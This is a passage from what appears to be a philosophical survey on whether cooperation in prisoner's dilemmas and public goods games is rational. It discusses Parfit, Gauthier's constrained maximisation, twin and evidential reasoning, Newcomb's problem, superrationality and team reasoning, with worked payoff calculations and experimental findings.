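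Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, had already asked what such cases show about a moral theory. In his later book he calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if everyone's aims under it are certain to be worse achieved when everyone follows it successfully than when nobody does. The self-interest theory of rationality, on which each person's aim is for his own life to go as well as possible, fits this definition because people who all follow it in a prisoner's dilemma end up with worse lives than if none of them had.

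The theory that defecting is rational does not fail by its own standard just because cooperators do better than defectors. Parfit imagines a group of cooperators telling a group of defectors that the cooperators are better off, even in self-interested terms. The defectors can answer that each cooperator is better off because the others cooperate. Starting from joint defection, Column's cooperation raises Row's payoff from 1 to 5, and Row's own cooperation then lowers it to 3. Both players end up better off than under joint defection, but each would have received 5 by defecting while the other cooperated.

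The self-interest theory is about how an individual should act, and it does not imply that a group whose members follow it will prosper. If citizens were choosing which code schools should teach, self-interest would lead them to vote for some version of morality. Parfit is right to see no inconsistency in this, because a vote on a shared code can change what everyone does, whereas one person's cooperation changes only what that person does.

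This defence makes it harder for a believer in self-interest to criticise people who hold that it is rational to pursue whatever aims one has at the moment. Parfit uses his own untidiness as an example. At any given time he achieves most by wasting no energy on tidying, but because he never tidies, he achieves less at every later time. A believer in self-interest would like to condemn this attitude as self-defeating over a lifetime. But the untidy person can reply, as the believer in self-interest did about groups, that his theory is about what to do at each moment, not about succeeding over time.

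Parfit thinks that common-sense morality cannot use this defence. Parents who each save their own child have done what that morality requires, yet more of the children it requires them to protect have died. He argues that on most views morality is an answer to the question of how everyone should act, so it must succeed when everyone follows it. He proposes that everyone should ideally stop giving priority to the people close to them when doing so is self-defeating.

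If some people won't comply, a parent should contribute to a shared good when he expects enough contributors for each one's children to do better than if nobody had contributed. Suppose the four players in the public goods game are parents who spend whatever they have on their children. If nobody gives, each family has 10. If two give, each giver still has 10, and if three give, each has 15, so at least three must give. But the third giver would have 20 for his children if he kept his money, which is why Parfit thinks parental love alone won't make him give.

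Under this rule, however, parents who expect nobody else to contribute do nothing wrong by keeping their money. The rule removes the temptation to exploit other contributors, but parents still need to trust one another, so they are left with something like an assurance game. Parfit also makes an exception for extreme cases. Parents who could let their own child die to save three strangers' children might not love their children, and he thinks it better on the whole that parents do.

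Robert Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, strongly rejects Parfit's claim that common-sense morality fails in its own terms. The claim covers only duties whose success depends partly on other people, so it does not apply to the duty not to lie, which a person can fulfil completely whatever others do. A parent can also give the same answer as the defectors, that he did his best for his own children and they suffered because the other parent did the same. Parfit's response depends on the view that morality is a collective code, and a parent who thinks of it as a set of personal duties need not accept that.

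Parfit has a further argument that avoids this difficulty. If the two parents could talk, common-sense morality would require each to promise to save the other's children in return for the same promise, because that would be best for his own children. It would also require them to keep their promises, whereas two purely self-interested people would have no reason to keep theirs. But Parfit's parents can't talk, and it is doubtful that people are bound by promises they would have made but didn't. The argument shows that parents who accept common-sense morality should want some way of making such agreements, but it is less clear that they act wrongly when they have no way to make them.

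### One person's choice and a group's failure

The claim that cooperating is irrational criticises one person's choice, whereas the claim that a group of rational people will fail predicts a result they will all regret. The two are easy to confuse because both are true in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs include everything the players care about. *Accounting for the “Tragedy” in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Tilley 1994) describes the tragedy as the fact that fully informed, rational players must reach an outcome that both like less than another.

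In other games only one of the statements is true. If the organiser of the public goods game multiplies the pot by 0.8, it would be irrational for a player who wants only money to give, but nobody loses when everyone keeps their money. Hobbes's moderates can end up at war even though it would not be irrational for any of them to keep the peace with neighbours he trusted.

A philosopher who wants to defend cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without changing the payoffs has to change the account of rationality. Gauthier judges a person's dispositions as well as his separate acts, and in theories of team reasoning each player asks what "we" should do. But a person can accept that cooperating alone would be irrational and still want the group to escape the dilemma. A purely selfish herder who earns 400 on the overgrazed pasture would earn 320 more if someone enforced a limit of 12 animals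 on everyone, including him.

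## Can it pay to be the kind of person who cooperates?

David Gauthier accepts that a player in a prisoner's dilemma always gets more by defecting, but he argues that a rational person may still cooperate. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he asks what kind of person it is in our interest to be, then judges individual choices by the answer. He offers this as a better reply than Hobbes gave to the agreement-breaking "Foole". His larger aim in the book is to show that self-interested people have reason to accept morality as a limit on pursuing their own interests.

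### Two dispositions

A straightforward maximiser makes whichever move gets him the most, so he always defects in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. A constrained maximiser keeps a mutually beneficial agreement with people she expects to keep it too, and defects against everyone else.

A constrained maximiser cooperates only conditionally, and she doesn't do it to protect her reputation. The philosopher Edward McClennen notes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) that she cooperates even in the last round of a series, when she has no future gains to protect. When straightforward maximising would not lead to a Pareto-inferior result, she behaves exactly like a straightforward maximiser.

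Gauthier measures the payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. Defecting alone is worth 1, joint cooperation 2/3, joint defection 1/3 and cooperating alone 0. Suppose first that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Two constrained maximisers cooperate and get 2/3 each. Every other pair defects and gets 1/3 each, because a constrained maximiser never cooperates with someone she knows will defect. Being constrained then never makes anyone worse off, and it makes two constrained maximisers better off when they meet.

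Parfit pointed out that an early version of the argument depended on this unrealistic assumption. In the book, Gauthier assumes instead that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty.

### How well must people read one another?

Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one who has misjudged him. Anyone who neither cooperates successfully, nor exploits someone, nor is exploited gets 1/3.

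- A constrained maximiser meets another with probability r, and with probability p they cooperate, which gains her 1/3. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 - r, and with probability q he exploits her, which costs her 1/3. Her average is 1/3 + rp/3 - (1 - r)q/3.
- A straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one with probability r, and with probability q he exploits her, which gains him 2/3. His average is 1/3 + 2rq/3.

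Her average is higher when rp - (1 - r)q is greater than 2rq. This simplifies to rp > (r + 1)q, so constraint pays only if p/q is greater than (r + 1)/r:

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must be more than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 11 |
| 1 in 4 | 5 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 |
| 9 in 10 | 2.1 |

However common constrained maximisers are, they do better than straightforward maximisers only if they cooperate with each other more than twice as often as straightforward maximisers exploit them. Suppose that half the population is constrained, and that constrained maximisers cooperate in 2/3 of their meetings with each other and are exploited in 1/5 of their meetings with straightforward maximisers. The ratio is then 3.33, which is just high enough, and constrained maximisers average 0.411 against 0.400 for the others.

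The condition also shows how much a person's best disposition depends on other people's. With the same p and q, the average payoffs for each kind of meeting are:

| | Meets a constrained maximiser | Meets a straightforward maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximiser** | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| **Straightforward maximiser** | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Constraint is a better disposition than straightforward maximisation if more than 3/7 of the population, about 43 per cent, is already constrained, and a worse one if fewer are. Choosing a disposition is therefore an assurance game. Gauthier's argument doesn't explain how a population of straightforward maximisers could reach that threshold.

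Franssen (1994) makes a similar objection in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. He thinks the argument works for one person who joins a population that simply follows rules. But when two rational people face each other and each chooses a disposition, he finds that both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. In the table, for example, each would have to expect the other to choose it too.

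### Is it rational to act on the disposition?

If enough people are constrained maximisers and can judge one another's dispositions well enough, a person has good reason to become one too. As the philosopher Stephen Darwall explains, Gauthier goes further and holds that constrained maximisation is the correct theory of rational conduct, not just a useful one to believe. On this view, cooperating is itself rational at the time of acting.

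Parfit's idea of rational irrationality counts against this step. He imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer affect him and the robber gains nothing by carrying out his threat. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. In the same way, it could be rational to become a constrained maximiser but irrational to cooperate.

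The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Hume's story of two farmers as a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Each needs the other's help, but neither cares about the other. The neighbour expects no help in return tomorrow, so he doesn't help today, and both lose their harvests.

If the first farmer were a constrained maximiser and his neighbour knew it, the neighbour would help, and both would get 2/3 instead of 1/3. But the next day, with his own corn in, the first farmer could get 1 by staying at home. Gauthier would tell him to help, because he would never have received any help if he had been the kind of person who stays at home. Parfit could reply that this was a good reason to have the disposition the day before, but that the farmer gains nothing from it once his corn is in.

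McClennen's account of resolute choice is an attempt to fill this gap. A resolute person chooses the best plan available and carries it out because she has chosen it, even if she could later do better by abandoning it. Someone who can't do this has to commit himself in some other way. The first farmer might leave a deposit with a third person, who would keep it if the farmer failed to help. This would persuade the neighbour, but a resolute farmer gets the same help without the trouble of arranging a deposit or the fee the third person may want.

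This is an advantage over people who have to give something up to bind themselves, but not over a farmer whose neighbour wrongly thinks him resolute, since that farmer gets 1. Parfit's objection therefore seems right. The benefit of the disposition comes from what the neighbour believed before he helped, and keeping the promise afterwards doesn't add to it.

Duncan MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks what a constraining disposition could be. If it is a psychological mechanism that makes a person cooperate, it explains her conduct, as a drug might, without making it rational. If it is a new set of preferences, in which she most prefers to keep her agreements, cooperating is rational for her, but she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

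The economist Robert Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, defends Gauthier against the charge that a rational cooperator is a contradiction in terms. He takes a payoff to describe what a person would choose if deciding alone between outcomes. The first farmer, choosing alone, would pick the outcome in which his neighbour helps him and he stays at home. It doesn't follow by definition that he must stay at home when he is dealing with the neighbour. Sugden is right that the question should stay open, which weakens Binmore's claim that the answer is trivial but doesn't show that Gauthier's answer is correct.

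Whether or not we call the cooperation rational, people who could acquire the disposition to cooperate and keep it would escape the dilemma. Joseph Heath observes in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) that Gauthier never specifies how they would acquire it. A person who could change her disposition at will would do best to drop it as soon as her partner had cooperated. The disposition therefore has to be hard to give up, which makes it more like a character trait than a decision.

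### Constrained maximisers and reciprocal cooperators

The rule "cooperate with those who would cooperate with you" is also hard to apply. When two constrained maximisers meet, each has to know what the other will do before she can decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two players who both follow the rule "do the same as the other" can satisfy it by both cooperating or by both defecting, and the rule doesn't determine which. If one player's rule is to copy the other and the other's rule is to do the opposite, they can't both follow their rules.

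The philosopher Peter Danielson dealt with this problem by treating dispositions as computer programs that can read and run one another. Some pairs of programs never make a move, because each is waiting for the other's result. But Danielson wrote an approximate constrained maximiser that cooperates with a copy of itself.

He prefers a different disposition, the reciprocal cooperator, who cooperates only if the other player would cooperate in return and would defect otherwise. The two dispositions differ in their treatment of people who cooperate with everyone:

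| Partner | Constrained maximiser gets | Reciprocal cooperator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Constrained maximiser | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well against every partner and exploits the unconditional cooperator. This is awkward for Gauthier, who wanted to derive morality from advantage. If people should adopt whatever disposition benefits them most, they should learn to exploit innocent people who always cooperate.

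One could defend the reciprocal cooperator as a protector of the group. Where everyone is constrained, unconditional cooperators do just as well as the others, so nothing stops them from becoming more common. If they did, straightforward maximisers could easily exploit them. But this defence concerns the group's welfare and would not excuse one person for cheating another who trusted her.

### Is it enough to seem constrained?

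A person gains by having others think her constrained, so the best policy may be to look like a constrained maximiser and defect. In the population where half are constrained, p is 2/3 and q is 1/5, straightforward maximisers exploit the constrained people they meet 20 per cent of the time. A skilled impostor who could do so more than 23 per cent of the time would do better than an honest constrained maximiser. If all the straightforward maximisers learned to do this, p/q would fall below 3, and nobody would gain by being constrained.

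Gauthier replies that constrained people have every reason to get better at spotting impostors, and that each improvement makes constraint more advantageous. But impostors have as much reason to get better at avoiding detection. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes an evolutionary arms race of this kind, which could end in a standoff or with one ability ahead of the other.

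The economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer suggested that emotions could give honest people an advantage. Sympathy and gratitude move people to be generous against their interest, and they show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) note a weakness in this theory in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*. A mutation would spread if it let some defectors give the same signals as easily as cooperators do.

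### Can strangers recognise a cooperator?

Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested the idea in 1993. Their 99 participants talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars, three times Gauthier's. Each player also predicted what the other two would do, and these 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

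Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) reported three similar studies in *We can see inside*. They found no sign that predictions were better than guesses in the first, with 60 people, but predictions were better in the other two, with 84 and 158 people. They then combined their results with those of Frank's team and two other groups. The odds that a player expected cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner was a cooperator as when the partner was a defector, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.34 to 3.57. They describe people's accuracy as "better than chance, but far from perfect".

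This is much less accuracy than Gauthier's argument requires. If players expect cooperation from 75 per cent of cooperators, an odds ratio of 2.19 means they expect it from 58 per cent of defectors. Suppose constrained maximisers cooperate whenever they expect cooperation, and judge each other independently. Two of them will then cooperate 56 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75), and a defector will exploit one of them 58 per cent of the time. The ratio p/q is therefore about 1, but it must be above 2 even where nearly everyone is constrained.

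However trusting people are, the ratio can't rise above 1.01 at this level of accuracy, or above 1.24 at the upper end of the confidence interval. For constraint to pay in an evenly divided population, the odds ratio would have to be about 11. If two constrained maximisers always came to the same judgement of each other, the ratio could reach 2.19, but constraint would then pay only if at least 84 per cent of people were constrained.

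The experiments probably understate how well people can predict each other in everyday life, where they can ask around and take longer over their judgements. Sparks and colleagues also left out players who openly said they would defect, whose partners had always believed them. The evidence about people who already know each other is limited and inconsistent. In an earlier experiment by Jeannette Brosig, the few acquainted players predicted each other perfectly, but acquainted players in the first of the three new studies were right 70 per cent of the time, below the 74.5 per cent expected by chance.

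Whether players know that a game is coming may matter too. Manson and colleagues had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes without telling them that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. The students cooperated in two thirds of their decisions, but they predicted one another's choices no better than chance. An earlier study had linked crossed arms, leaning back and touching the hands or face to selfish play, but these didn't predict defection here.

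When players know about the game in advance, they can make promises, and the task becomes detecting lies. Gauthier's theory is about people who make agreements, so the announced games test it more fairly. The unannounced game gives less support to the idea that a cooperative character shows in ordinary conversation.

*Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* (Schniter and Shields, 2024) reports a later study in which 422 people online predicted the choices of 94 students. The raters saw a silent clip of two or three seconds, a photograph, a label giving the student's gender, or only an identification number. Photographs and clips improved the predictions, but no more than the gender label did. In the first round 86 per cent of the women and 61 per cent of the men had cooperated, so it helped to know a player's gender. The raters' predictions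 were better for the second round, after they had seen what each pair had done in the first.

Someone's past conduct therefore seems a better guide than their appearance to whether they will cooperate. But a person whose past conduct is known has a selfish reason to behave well, so they can cooperate without a constraining disposition.

### Herders and people without a government

Gauthier's condition applies to pairs. A constrained maximiser who meets one person at a time can cooperate with one and defect against the next, but a herder's choice between 12 and 20 animals affects all her neighbours at once, so she can't cooperate with only the honest ones. If three of the other four herders keep 20 and the fourth keeps 12, she still earns 432 by keeping 12, more than the 400 she would earn if everyone kept 20. A constrained maximiser who cooperates whenever this leaves her better off than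 universal defection would therefore cooperate despite the three free riders.

Gauthier calls such a person broadly compliant. He recommends being narrowly compliant instead, cooperating only when the result will be nearly fair and nearly as good as possible for everyone. A narrowly compliant herder would go back to 20 animals, but this would also hurt the one neighbour who had kept to 12. The herders would need a fence or a guard to shut out only the free riders, and someone would have to pay for it.

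In Hobbes's state of nature, the greater difficulty is the harm a mistake can do. Suppose that attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 4, mutual peace 3, mutual attack 2 and staying peaceful under attack 0. By the same calculation as before, if half the people are constrained, p/q must be more than 4 for constraint to be the better policy. If staying peaceful under attack is worth -16, because it usually means death, p/q must be more than 20. Constrained maximisation is therefore a more plausible account of how acquaintances can trade honestly than of how strangers could disarm.

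## Can reasoning as a twin or as a team justify cooperating?

A constrained maximiser has to judge what kind of person she is dealing with, and strangers judge each other badly. But both players in a prisoner's dilemma know that they face the same choice, with the same payoffs and the same arguments for each move. Some philosophers think this likeness is itself a reason to cooperate, because two people who think alike will probably make the same move. Others think the players should ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Neither idea changes the payoffs, and both apply to a game that people play only once.

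### Treating one's own choice as evidence

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let m be the chance that the two players make the same move. If Row cooperates, Column also cooperates with probability m, so Row gets 3m on average. If Row defects, Column defects with probability m and cooperates otherwise, so Row gets m + 5(1 - m), which is 5 - 4m. Row does better on average by cooperating when m is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If Column were an exact copy of Row, m would be 1, and Row would get 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

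For any prisoner's dilemma, the limit on m is (T - S)/((T - S) + (R - P)). Because T - S is always larger than R - P, the limit is above one half, though only slightly with some payoffs.

This calculation follows evidential decision theory, under which people should choose the act they would be happiest to learn they had chosen. Row's choice is evidence of how Column probably thinks, even though it has no effect on Column. Causal decision theory counts only an act's effects, so on this theory Row should use the same probability q that Column will cooperate when evaluating either move. Cooperating then gives 3q on average and defecting gives 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q whatever q is, which is the dominance argument again.

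Even under evidential decision theory, strangers rarely have reason to cooperate in this game. Gold and Sugden (2007) report in *Theories of Team Agency* that 40 to 50 per cent of people typically cooperate when they play once, anonymously and for money. If this is all Row knows about Column, Row's own choice adds no information about what Column will do. If 45 per cent of people cooperate, Row's average payoff is 1.35 from cooperating and 2.80 from defecting.

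Row's choice is evidence of Column's only if Row is unsure how people in general behave. Suppose Row thinks it equally likely that 80 per cent of people cooperate and that 20 per cent do, and considers herself typical. If she cooperates, she should raise her estimate of the chance that she lives among the more cooperative people from 1/2 to 4/5. The chance that Column cooperates is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent, which is still too low for this reasoning to justify cooperating. The two possible rates would have to be at least as far apart as about 83 and 17 per cent.

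### The link to Newcomb's problem

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person sees a transparent box containing a thousand dollars and an opaque box containing either a million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take that box alone, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. One-boxers take only the opaque box because people who do so usually find the million. Two-boxers take both because the contents are already settled, so taking both always brings a thousand dollars more than taking the opaque box alone.

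In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) retold the prisoners' story with the same sums. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. T is $1,001,000, R is $1,000,000, P is $1,000 and S is $0.

For each prisoner, the other's choice takes the place of the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Lewis argues that this difference is not essential. The prediction could come before, during or after the player's choice, as long as she cannot affect whether she gets the million. Nobody even has to make a prediction if the million depends on some process that could be used to make one. The best such process would be to put a replica of the player in the same position and see what it did. Another prisoner is a poor replica, but with these payoffs the chance of matching moves needs only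 to exceed 50.05 per cent.

Lewis himself would defect however alike the prisoners were. Whether or not the other prisoner leaves his thousand, Lewis ends up a thousand dollars richer by taking his own. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, one-boxers point out that they are the ones with the millions, and Lewis's two-boxer answers that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Parfit's defectors gave the cooperators a similar answer.

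Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis should have drawn the opposite conclusion. He imagines a universe whose two halves contain exact doubles. A man who wants a bird killed in the other half need only throw a stone in his own, because his double is certain to throw one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it just as good as real causation for getting things done. His argument is persuasive for exact doubles, but much less so for two ordinary prisoners, who may well act differently.

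According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have argued that the two puzzles differ significantly, and philosophers still disagree about what to choose. The entry adds that real twins cooperate more often than strangers in experiments, but nothing suggests that they do so because of the twin argument. Decision theorists therefore have no agreed answer for players who expect to make the same choice, but they agree that defecting is better when Row's choice gives her no evidence about Column's.

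### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) describes a test he ran in 1983. He asked twenty friends to each choose one move, which he would use against each of the other nineteen, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each friend would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter told them to aim only to win as much money as possible for themselves, and not to consult one another.

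He expected most of them to cooperate. He reasoned that if logic determines the answer, every rational person will reach it, just as all schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 correctly get 39. So either all twenty would cooperate and get $57 each, or all would defect and get $19 each, and everyone would prefer $57. Hofstadter calls people superrational if they reason like this and rely on one another to do so. He thought a superrational person should cooperate even if the others had already sealed their answers in envelopes.

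Fourteen friends defected and got $43 each, while six cooperated and got $15 each. Some of the cooperators had other reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector. One friend, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's argument. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed the others felt the same, and worked out that defecting would earn him about three times as much. Hofstadter complained that Buresh treated his doubts, but not his final decision, as typical.

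Superrationality doesn't always recommend cooperating. If both players cooperate with probability p, each gets 1 + 3p - p² on average, which is highest when p is 1. But if T were 8 instead of 5, the average would be 1 + 6p - 4p², which is highest when p is 3/4. Superrational players would then each defect a quarter of the time and average 3.25, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

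Binmore (2007), in *Game Theory*, calls the argument the fallacy of the twins. He accepts that two rational people facing the same problem will choose alike, but argues that this doesn't mean Bob will copy Alice whatever she does. If defecting is rational, Bob will defect even if Alice makes a mistake and cooperates. Binmore adds that players whose moves were correlated would not be choosing independently, so they would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Elsewhere he traces what he calls the "Symmetry Fallacy" to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport.

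Binmore's point about Bob defeats Hofstadter's version. A schoolgirl can expect others to get the same answer as she does if they all divide correctly, but she can't make 49 the right answer by writing it down. In the same way, knowing that rational people will agree doesn't determine what they should agree on. Schmidt-Petri is right that the symmetry of the game is enough to make two payoff-maximising players behave alike, without any special predictor, but they also behave alike when both defect.

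Binmore's claim about independence is weaker, because Lewis's prisoners can be alike without influencing each other. Two people with the same upbringing may tend to make the same move, and the payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma. Binmore also says that Newcomb's problem is contradictory, because it requires Alice to choose freely after Bob has perfectly predicted her choice. But Lewis's version needs only a prediction slightly better than chance. Binmore replies that even then a dominated move can't be optimal, which evidential decision theorists deny.

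The evidential argument also works in large groups, where causal reasons for giving are weakest. In the four-player public goods game, giving costs a player a net 5 and every other gift brings her 5, so she breaks even if giving leads her to expect one more gift from the other three. With a hundred players and a doubled pot, the net cost is 9.80 and each other gift brings her 0.20, so she must expect 49 more gifts from the other 99. Giving would therefore have to raise her estimate of each other player's chance of giving by about 33 percentage points in the small group and about 50 in the large one.

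People use a similar argument to urge each other to vote, saying that thousands of like-minded citizens will do whatever one voter does. Binmore answers that the other citizens' decisions won't change if that voter stays at home. A voter who accepts causal decision theory should agree with him.

### What should we do?

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach and the philosopher Natalie Gold argue that game theorists have assumed too much about who is making the decision. They start from a game called Hi-Lo, which has no conflict of interest. Two players who can't talk each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. In experiments nearly everyone chooses High. But under standard theory, High is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is more than 1/3 likely to choose it, and the theory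 gives her no reason to think so.

In team reasoning, a player asks which combination of moves would be best for the group, and then does her part in it. In Hi-Lo she chooses High, because the best combination is for both players to choose High. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, joint cooperation gives the players an average of 3, compared with 2.5 if one defects and 1 if both do. If the team's goal is to maximize this average, each player should cooperate.

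According to Gold and Sugden, team reasoning requires that each player regard the two of them as a single unit pursuing one goal, and that one combination of choices serve that goal better than any other. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

They reply to Binmore that payoffs describe what a player wants to achieve as an individual. They accept that defecting is the only rational choice for someone who sees the game as a problem "for me", but someone who sees it as a problem "for us" has a different goal, so defecting need not be rational for her.

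Team reasoning is also more than concern for the other player. Gold and Sugden take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0 and suppose that each player separately wants to raise the average payoff. The average is 8 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 6 if neither does. Each player should then cooperate only if the other is likely enough to, so the two unselfish players are in another Hi-Lo game. Team reasoners would both cooperate, because that combination gives the highest average.

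Team reasoning is limited because it needs a single best combination of actions. When ten herders could feed their animals in barns for 15 each, the best plan was for four to graze, but there are 210 ways to choose the four. A herder can't work out by team reasoning whether she is one of them, so the group still needs a lottery or a rota.

### When the other player may not be on the team

Bacharach doubted that everyone sees the prisoner's dilemma as a shared problem. He compared it to the drawing that looks like a duck to some people and a rabbit to others. One player notices that both gain from cooperating, while another notices that her partner could double-cross her. He therefore supposed that each player has a probability, ω (omega), of thinking in terms of "we". Players who think this way know ω and choose the best plan for the team, and the rest defect.

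With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the plan is for team reasoners to cooperate. Both players then cooperate with probability ω², exactly one does with probability 2ω(1 - ω), and neither does with probability (1 - ω)². The average results are:

| ω | Mean of the two payoffs | Payoff of the worse-off player | Own payoff of a team reasoner | Own payoff of an individual reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
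| 0.2 | 1.56 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.76 | 1.96 | 2.40 | 4.20 |

If everyone defected, the figure would be 1 in every column. A team that wants the highest mean payoff should therefore cooperate however small ω is. A team that cares about the worse-off player should cooperate only if ω is more than 1/2.

Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, says Sugden objects to the first kind of team. He sees team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage, so it should not leave anyone involved worse off. When ω is less than 1/3, a team reasoner gets less than 1 on average and would have done better if everyone had defected. Bacharach accepted that this could happen, and thought identifying with a group might explain why some nationalists are ready to die for their cause. Sugden's team reasoners do their part only if they have reason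 to believe the others will do theirs. This protects them, but they won't cooperate with a stranger who can't provide that assurance.

Donald Regan's moral theory, cooperative utilitarianism, requires even more of cooperators. Under this theory, those willing to cooperate should together produce the best result they can, given what everyone else does. On the pasture with five herders, total income is highest with 60 animals. If one herder is certain to keep 20, the other four should keep 10 each, earning 600 each while he earns 1,200. If two insist on 20, the other three should share the remaining 20 animals and earn 400 each, the same as if everyone overgrazed. If three insist on 20, the last two herders should keep no animals.

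### Kantian optimisation on the pasture

The economist John Roemer reaches the joint plan without giving the group a goal of its own. In what he calls Kantian optimisation, each person keeps his or her own preferences. A herder asks whether she would gain if everyone changed their herds in the same proportion, rather than whether she would gain by changing hers alone. At a Kantian equilibrium, nobody would gain from any such proportional change.

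Suppose all five herders each keep 20 animals and earn 400. A herder who alone cuts her herd to 18 earns 396, so she has no reason to do it. If all five cut their herds to 18, each earns 540. A Kantian herder would therefore want everyone to keep cutting until each had 12 animals, 60 in total. Each herder then earns 720, and none would want all the herds to grow or shrink further by the same proportion.

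The rule fixes the total but not each herder's share. Herds of 24, 12, 12, 6 and 6 also add up to 60, and none of their owners would want everyone to expand or shrink by the same percentage, although the owner of 24 animals earns four times as much as an owner of 6. Roemer considers another version, in which everyone adds or removes the same number of animals. In this example, that version allows only equal herds of 12, because owners of smaller herds would want everyone to add animals and owners of larger herds would want everyone to remove some.

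Binmore dismisses Kant's categorical imperative as wishful thinking. But Roemer's herder need not believe that her choice makes the others follow. She trusts them to reason as she does. If she is wrong, and keeps 12 animals while the others keep 20, she earns 336.

### Does an individual have a reason to join?

Gold and Colman (2018) write that theories of team reasoning can explain why mutually beneficial cooperation is rational. This is right for people who already reason as a team, but it leaves open why a person should start. Bacharach claimed only that cooperating is rational for someone who identifies with the group and shares its goal, not that anyone ought to identify with it. In his theory, people come to think in terms of "us" through a psychological process, while in Sugden's they decide whether to endorse team reasoning. Gold points out that neither step has to be instrumentally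 rational, that is, judged by how well it serves a given goal.

The philosopher Susan Hurley tried to fill this gap by arguing that people should ask which unit of decision, such as an individual or a group, would best serve goals that belong to nobody in particular, and then do their part in it. This gives a reason to cooperate to someone who already accepts such goals, but not to a herder who cares only about her own income, since she still earns most by breaking the joint plan while the others keep to it.

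The case for joining a team is much stronger where joint cooperation is already an equilibrium. A Hi-Lo player who expects the other to choose High gains nothing by leaving the team. The same is true of two of Hobbes's moderates who trust each other, but a dominator would still gain by leaving. For the moderates, team reasoning picks out the better of two equilibria.

### Telling team reasoning from its rivals

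Experiments cannot easily show that people reason as a team, because other ways of thinking can lead to the same move. Nearly everyone chooses High in Hi-Lo, for instance, but Gold and Sugden accept that most plausible theories of imperfect rationality also predict this, since High has the larger payoff.

Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose had people play games in which the best combination of moves for the team was not an equilibrium. They presented some games as everyday stories and others as abstract tables, and most players preferred the team's move to the equilibrium move. This counts against the view that people simply maximise their own payoffs. But, as Gold notes, the combinations that were best for the team also gave the players the largest total payoff, so people who reasoned individually but cared about each other's money might have chosen the same moves.

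Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden tested team reasoning against the theory that people guess what others would pick without much thought and then pick the same thing. They asked some people just to pick an item from a set, others to guess what somebody had picked, and others to try to choose the same item as a partner. One of their two experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported the guessing theory, so they concluded that how people reason depends on the context.

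Binmore has another explanation for cooperation in the laboratory. He thinks an unfamiliar game reminds people of a social norm they follow in daily life. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a public goods game among the Orma, an East African people, her assistants at once called it the "harambee" game, after the village collections that pay for schools. The Orma gave generously, although the experiment, unlike the village collections, had no penalty for keeping the money.

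Binmore predicts that players will drop the norm as they learn that the laboratory game is different. But people who meet defectors might also stop thinking of the group as "us", so a fall in cooperation would fit both explanations. The two explanations differ on why the Orma gave at the start. On Binmore's account, the habit comes from villages where neighbours deal with one another repeatedly and can punish anyone who doesn't contribute.

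## Does repetition make cooperation rational?

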